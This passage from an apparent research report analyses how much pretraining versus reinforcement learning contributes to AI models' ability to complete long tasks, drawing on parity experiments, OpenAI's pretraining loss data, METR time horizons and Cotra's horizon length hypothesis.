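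The training text mixed short solutions, which gave only the answer, with long ones, which gave the running product after each number (here −1, −1, −1, +1, +1) so that every step was a simple multiplication. Computer scientists believe that a neural network needs exponentially many examples to learn parity from short solutions but can learn it easily from long ones. Tsilivis and colleagues varied the share of long solutions to model internet text, where full working is rarer than bare answers.

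With lists of 50 numbers, a small transformer learned the task quickly when 75% of the solutions were long. When 25% were long and the model always chose its most probable next token, it was still guessing after almost 13 million examples. The cut-off was at about one-third long solutions.

That cut-off follows from how the solutions begin. Every long solution starts by repeating the first number in the list. A short solution gives only the answer, which the model cannot predict and which matches the first number half the time. If 25% of solutions are long, the first token matches the first number in 25% of examples because the solution is long, and in another 37.5% by coincidence. After writing that token, the model gives a long solution a probability of only 25/62.5, or 40%. Stopping is more probable, so the model stops, and its answer is right only half the time. The two options become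 equally probable when exactly one-third of the solutions are long.

The model had learned the long method. When the researchers sampled answers at random from its probabilities, it wrote a long solution about a quarter of the time. Its overall accuracy was 62.5%, as expected if the long solutions were always right and the short ones were right half the time.

Reinforcement learning could then select for the long solutions. If training keeps only correct answers, it keeps all the long ones and half the short ones, so the odds of a long solution double in each round. A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is past the cut-off. Starting from one long solution in a thousand, an idealised model would need nine rounds to pass it. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a tiny amount of reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, and the typical answer grew from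 one token to 50. In a simplified setting, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning is efficient provided that long solutions are not exponentially rare.

Reinforcement learning could fail when it began too early in pretraining. The model's answers became longer, but it had not yet learned to get them right. This is direct, though small-scale, evidence that good pretraining reduces how much reinforcement learning a model needs, and that reinforcement learning cannot always make up for poor pretraining.

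The same behaviour appeared when models learned to multiply numbers, and when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems. But the theory assumes that the pretraining text contains complete and correct demonstrations. This is realistic for school mathematics, whereas the record of a software project lasting several months often omits the reasoning and the failed attempts, so the model may have few complete examples for reinforcement learning to amplify.

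### What OpenAI's loss data add

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much the pretraining of commercial models had improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured log-perplexity, the average loss per token, on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that this number does not depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore isolates the contribution of pretraining, at least to prediction.

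*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes the post and gives several of the values. The loss is easier to interpret when converted into a probability.

| Model or range | Loss per token | Typical probability of the true next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
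| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

(The probability is a geometric mean, which is the exponential of minus the loss.)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate but takes about one year at the later rate.

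The years when the loss improved slowly are more useful for judging long tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Over part of that period, METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's models rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

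GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model released 11 months later, are the closest thing to a matched pair. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about nine minutes and o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half. A tenfold increase with almost no change in loss is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining suffices.

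The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.91, so the change could have hidden real progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

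A flat average loss can also hide improvements that matter for long tasks. If a developer trained a base model to use much longer documents, its loss on ordinary code might hardly change. The chart also leaves out the benefit of reaching the same loss with a smaller model, which can be given more reinforcement learning for the same money.

### What a falling loss implies about long tasks

Pretraining loss has fallen quickly since February 2026, and some of the most impressive results in mathematics came from models in this period of rapid decline. Better prediction evidently gives later training a stronger starting point, but it is harder to tell how much it helps with long tasks.

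METR's time horizon grew at about the same pace after the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall seven times as fast. Its doubling time was about 3.6 months in November 2026, compared with about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. If task length followed loss closely, the horizon should have started growing noticeably faster. The comparison is rough, because METR tests several companies' models and had changed its tasks, and a slowdown in reinforcement learning could have cancelled out a gain from pretraining.

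The cause of the faster fall is disputed. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster fall reflects one company catching up and is a poor guide to what pretraining will achieve next year.

Loss also does not measure some of what makes a model good at long tasks. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity. Yet in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning allowed models to carry out hundreds of steps instead of one or two. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although he is struck by how well it tracks models' apparent performance in practice.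 Nor could anyone have predicted these abilities from the loss curve. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that not one person on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Researchers can separate the two contributions more carefully in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from this loss and the model's release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether he measured the loss on code,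 web text or other material, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only a greater emphasis on code.

The release date is a proxy for everything that changed after pretraining, including fine-tuning on the output of stronger models and longer reasoning at the time of use, so the 52% can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. All 19 were reasoning models, so the figure excludes the initial jump from adding reasoning. The index also combines many benchmarks, most of which don't directly measure endurance. The result still suggests that neither stage of training accounts for nearly all the recent progress.

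### Which claim fits best

Pretraining must contribute more than a little, because reinforcement learning needs some success to reward. An untrained model choosing at random among 100,000 possible tokens would write a particular ten-token command correctly about once in 10^50 attempts. One could still argue that pretraining supplies language, facts and the ability to write working code, while persistence and judgement over many steps come from reinforcement learning. The evidence against this is indirect. In the parity experiments, reinforcement learning failed when it came before the model had learned the steps, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that it extended skills only near the edge of what a model could already do. But the parity solutions were 50 tokens long, so those results may not apply to a week of software work.

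The claim that pretraining suffices fits the evidence less well, because horizons grew tenfold between GPT-4o and o3 without a comparable improvement in prediction. Even if the ability was already present and only had to be elicited, as defenders of the claim can argue, eliciting it on long tasks meant making hundreds of steps reliable, which took a large training effort.

The best-supported claim is that pretraining reduces how much further training a model needs to learn long tasks. This explains why reinforcement learning works so quickly on pretrained models, and why large gains can follow while the loss hardly changes. It is also close to the view of Pachocki, who writes that AI's various methods are "mostly harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Models still need some further training, though, and the claim is weakest on how much, because none of these comparisons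 measures how much practice a model needs as tasks get longer.

A more direct test would start with several base models that differ only in their pretraining loss. Researchers would give each one reinforcement learning on tasks that take a person an hour, and record how much training it needed before it could complete half of a set of ten-hour tasks. The best base models would need almost none if pretraining suffices, while all the models would need about the same amount if pretraining contributes little. If the amount needed fell steeply as pretraining loss decreased, that would show that better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more efficient, and the size of the drop would measure by how much.

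## Does a longer feedback loop require proportionally more training compute?

In Cotra's formula, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much training compute. In the one experiment that isolated the effect, the compute requirement rose almost in proportion once the horizon was long, but the experiment allowed no shortcuts. Developers usually teach most skills on short tasks and add practice on longer tasks later, so the compute required depends mainly on how much practice on long tasks a model still needs.

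### The horizon length hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Epoch AI researcher Pablo Villalobos examined Cotra's assumption. As he states it, the compute needed to learn a task is proportional to the task's horizon length multiplied by a power of the model's size, with the same power for every task. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. If the hypothesis is right, a model of a given size could need up to 100 million times as much compute to learn to run a company as to learn to balance a pole.

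The main theoretical reason to expect proportional scaling is noise. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and receives only a total reward. The training algorithm has to estimate each action's effect from a total that also reflects the other 99. If every action adds the same amount of independent randomness, the total has 100 times the variance of a single reward. The algorithm then needs about 100 times as many actions to estimate their effects equally well.

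Villalobos found the measurements inconclusive. The hypothesis requires one exponent for all tasks, but published estimates of how data needs grow with model size range from about 0.3 to 1.6, by one reader's account of his graph. He did not count this as a refutation, because the estimates are noisy and the most careful one, for language, gave the value of 1 that theory suggests. But for a model with 3e14 parameters, the scale Cotra considered, changing the exponent by only 0.1 changes the data requirement by a factor of 28, nearly as much as the difference between a horizon of one second and the 32-second middle of her short band.

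### Changing only the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of horizon length by itself. Their model labelled images of handwritten digits and immediately received a point for each correct label. The images came in random order, so no answer could affect a later reward. The researchers lengthened the horizon artificially by also crediting each answer with a gradually shrinking share of the points for later answers. At a horizon of 1, only the answer's own point counted. At 256, the longest horizon they tried, most of the credit came from unrelated images.

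They derived an approximate formula for the noise in the learning signal at horizon h:

noise = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise in the task itself, and B is the noise from crediting answers with rewards they did not cause. The bracket is zero at a horizon of 1 and grows almost linearly at long horizons. The data required is proportional to the noise, so the model should need a fixed amount of data plus an amount proportional to the horizon. For example, if B is a tenth of A, going from a horizon of 1 to 10 raises the data requirement by 81%, while going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by more than nine.

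The researchers then counted how many images models of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed the predicted line closely, though less so at short horizons and for larger models. At very short horizons, the number of images needed fell as the horizon grew, probably because of poorly tuned training settings.

This supports Cotra's assumption for long horizons, but Hilton and colleagues did not know whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough to make the fixed part negligible. Their digit task also lacked most of what makes long work hard, since the model never had to explore or build on an earlier answer. They found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1. Dota 2's longer horizon could explain this, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

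Nobody seems to have directly replicated the result. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites it but varies how many steps an agent may take, not how widely the algorithm spreads credit.

The earlier paper *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) proves that, for problems small enough to list every situation in a table, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal strategy can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the horizon. Each episode also gets longer, so the total experience still grows slightly faster than the horizon, and the result is not evidence against proportional growth. Cotra's formula has almost the same structure, because it multiplies H by a number of data points that depends only on the model's size.

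### Practising short tasks first

Villalobos's main objection is that developers don't have to train a model directly on the long task. They can start with a related task or easier versions of the long one, then use only a little data from the long task itself. In that case, applying the hypothesis to the full horizon would overestimate the compute required. He suspected that even people learn much of how to run a company from feedback that arrives within hours or days.

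If the trainer rewards only complete success, the training compute needed can rise much faster than the horizon. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes all 20 about once in a million attempts, and the other attempts teach it almost nothing. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that the number of attempts needed under this kind of training grows exponentially with the number of steps, but only polynomially if the agent masters shorter versions first.

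They also tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They chained school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. Before this training, the model solved 83% of single problems but only 3.6% of chains of five. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 39% of those chains, so it seems to have lacked some skill that single problems do not require. Training on single problems first, then on chains of two, three, four and five, raised its accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%. The same compute spent only on chains of five lowered it from 3.6% to 1.5%, and a random mix of lengths lowered it to zero.

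Starting with short tasks does not always save compute. In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues kept the total number of problems fixed but replaced some of the long chains, which are scarce, with short ones. After a moderate shift towards short chains, the model could still do as well, but it had to process more training tokens in total.

Models also seem to need some practice at the full length of a task. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small model that learned to complete four-step workflows perfectly by imitating correct actions. It completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and no sixteen-step ones. Its later actions got worse even when the researchers restored the correct earlier steps, so accumulated errors were not the only cause.

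Training on workflows of the target length gave high success at all three lengths with 800 individual actions per run, which made up 200 four-step workflows but only 50 sixteen-step ones. The runs differed in other ways, so they are not a controlled test of efficiency. The model also got feedback on every action, so its training horizon stayed short even on the sixteen-step workflows.

Researchers who use reinforcement learning have found several ways to reduce the cost of long episodes:

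- They can reward partial progress. In experiments with simulated household tasks, *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) found that more than 73% of attempts gave no learning signal when only full success counted. Rewarding milestones raised the share of useful attempts from 23.7% to 82.0%.
- They can lengthen episodes gradually. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research difficult questions, reports that long episodes early in training mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.
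- They can stop lengthening episodes when it no longer helps. Zhang and colleagues found that success levelled off beyond a certain step limit while the cost kept rising. They set the limit slightly above the length that 90% of successful attempts stay within, which saved up to 25% of the tokens per training step.

Some models may not need to practise on full-length tasks. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they ever used on one in training. He considers this a recent development that AI companies are still learning to exploit.

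### How rare would long practice have to be?

If training mixes short and long tasks, H is the average length of a data point. Suppose each data point lasts either one subjective second or one subjective year, and every subjective second takes the same compute to process.

| Share of data points that last a year | Average horizon | Share of compute spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.7 days | more than 99.99% |
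| 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 33 seconds | 97% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.3 seconds | 24% |

If one person thinks 1% of the data must be long and another thinks one part in 100 million is enough, their compute estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than 200,000, even if they agree about everything else, including how long the longest tasks are.

On Cotra's central assumptions, a brain-sized model needs about 6.5e14 data points, so even the smallest share in the table, one in 100 million, amounts to 6.5 million year-long episodes. A model could therefore train with an average horizon close to one second and still get far more practice at long tasks than any person does.

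In Cotra's decay model, each timescale gets the same fraction, q, of the data left after the shorter timescales get theirs. This reproduces her published averages if there are ten timescales, each ten times as long as the one before, and the longest gets all the remaining data. With each step up, data points are ten times as long but their number is multiplied by 1 − q, so the timescale's contribution to the average is multiplied by 10 × (1 − q).

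| q | Share of data at the longest length | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 80% | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

When q is 90%, the factor is exactly one, and each length up to the longest contributes about the same amount. Raising q from 80% to 90% shortens the average about a hundredfold. Nobody has measured q for a real model, and the formula is so sensitive to q that a rough guess is of little use for forecasting.

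Cotra considered tying the share of long data to the size of the human genome. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the number of connections in the brain, so evolution may have had relatively little to specify about behaviour over long periods. Her median requirement under this "genome anchor" was 3e33 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than for her long band. She was sceptical because the same reasoning implied that meta-learning, such as training a model to pick up new video games, would have cost only $2 million to $3 million in 2020, yet nobody had done it.

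### How developers divide their compute

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for each stage of training, but the share that goes to reinforcement learning has grown. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training drove their gains for 18 months. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources that leading post-training now demands to those that pretraining demanded at the start of 2023, when pretraining was moving out of most researchers' reach.

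Spending figures can overstate the amount of computation in reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning and at 15% to 35% during pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a dollar buys half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

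Suppose a company divides its computation equally between pretraining and long episodes. The episodes are so few that they barely change the number of data points, and the average horizon is only double that of pretraining alone. If 90% of the computation went to long episodes, the average would be ten times that of pretraining alone. In both cases, the average depends very little on whether an episode lasts an hour or a month. By this measure, current models are still near the bottom of Cotra's short band, although companies now spend heavily on training with long episodes.

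Total training compute is also far below Cotra's estimates. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, citing Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Cotra's short-band median is a hundred thousand times that limit. Her figure was for a brain-sized model that could transform the economy, so the gap doesn't directly test the effect of horizon length. But her formula allowed smaller models to train at long horizons with feasible amounts of compute. By her calculation, the video-game learner, with its one-hour horizon, needed only 2e25 FLOP.

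### One bit per attempt

Training episodes are already long by the standards of 2020. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord takes 10,000 tokens per episode as a reasonable minimum for training early reasoning models on their longest problems. He guesses about a million for software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. At the reading speed used in Cotra's figures, 10,000 tokens take about 53 minutes and a million take 3.7 days, both within her medium band.

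Ord is concerned that a model can learn very little from an episode that long. He estimates that each token provides about three bits of new information late in pretraining. An attempt graded only as pass or fail provides at most one bit in total, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it provides 0.08 bits. With episodes of a million tokens, reinforcement learning therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation.

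If an attempt yields one bit of information however long it is, the compute needed per bit rises in proportion to the length of the attempt. This is close to a restatement of the horizon length hypothesis.

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he gives several reasons for caution. Partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a careless internet comment. How much the inefficiency matters also depends on how many bits a pretrained model still needs. At one bit per attempt, a million bits would take at least a million attempts, or a trillion tokens if each attempt were a million tokens long. That is a tenth of the 10 trillion tokens on which Ord assumes GPT-4 was pretrained, so it would be expensive but affordable. A billion bits would take a thousand times as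 many tokens, which would be unaffordable.

He suspects that because reinforcement learning provides so little information, it will make models very good at the tasks they practise without improving them much at others. *h1* offers a small counterexample. After the model practised only chains of mathematics problems, its accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although it got slightly worse at geometry.

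In a related argument, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation when a model is used takes about 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started from a very low base, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

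A fixed inefficiency cannot explain poor scaling by itself, because it multiplies the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor. But the inefficiency grows if episodes get longer as training continues. If episode length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps, with episodes ten times as long.

### Is effective horizon length well defined?

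Some critics doubt that effective horizon length is defined clearly enough to test. One reader of Cotra's draft pointed out that her definition describes an amount of data, while her formula uses subjective seconds per data point. Converting between the two requires assuming how much of a model's data corresponds to a second of human experience. Reading speed gives a usable rate for text, but the choice of rate would be much more arbitrary for a robot or a program that designs chips, and it would directly affect the forecast.

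Readers also disagreed about the horizon of GPT-3. It received feedback after every token, which suggests a horizon of about a third of a second. But it could read up to 2,048 tokens at once, or about 11 minutes of text, so one reader argued that its tasks could have horizons of up to that length. On this view, its 300 billion training tokens amounted to roughly 150 million full-length examples. The two horizons differ by a factor of 2,048, and only the longer one falls within Cotra's short band, which starts at one second.

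Cotra's definition refers to the data processed during training, which favours counting the horizon of pretraining as one token. But if the horizon depends only on the training method, the formula cannot explain why a model might learn to summarise articles years before it can work as a personal assistant, since both abilities could come from the same pretraining. Cotra mostly avoids this problem by imagining a model trained directly on a single transformative task, so that the training and the task have the same horizon. The two horizons can differ when a model is trained on one task and then performs another, which is how developers have used language models since GPT-3.

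The blogger Jacob Cannell, who has written about the efficiency of the brain, made a more basic objection. He argued that if horizon length strongly affected training, machine learning researchers would already be measuring it and including it in their scaling laws. He thought the most sensible interpretation of horizon length was the scarcity of rewards in reinforcement learning, a problem that brains and advanced networks avoid by also learning from constant prediction. He added that if meta-learning required a long horizon, developers could do without it.

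Reinforcement learning researchers no longer ignore the horizon. Hilton and colleagues measured its effect, and researchers who train agents now routinely adjust the length of episodes. But they do this to save compute on a particular task, and nobody has measured Cotra's H for a full-scale language model.

Villalobos suggested a more testable version of the hypothesis, in which each phase of training has its own horizon, such as one token for pretraining and a whole reply or task for reinforcement learning. A forecaster would then estimate the compute for each phase separately. He had not tried this, but he thought researchers could test it with fairly simple experiments, training models on one task with several combinations of short- and long-horizon rewards.
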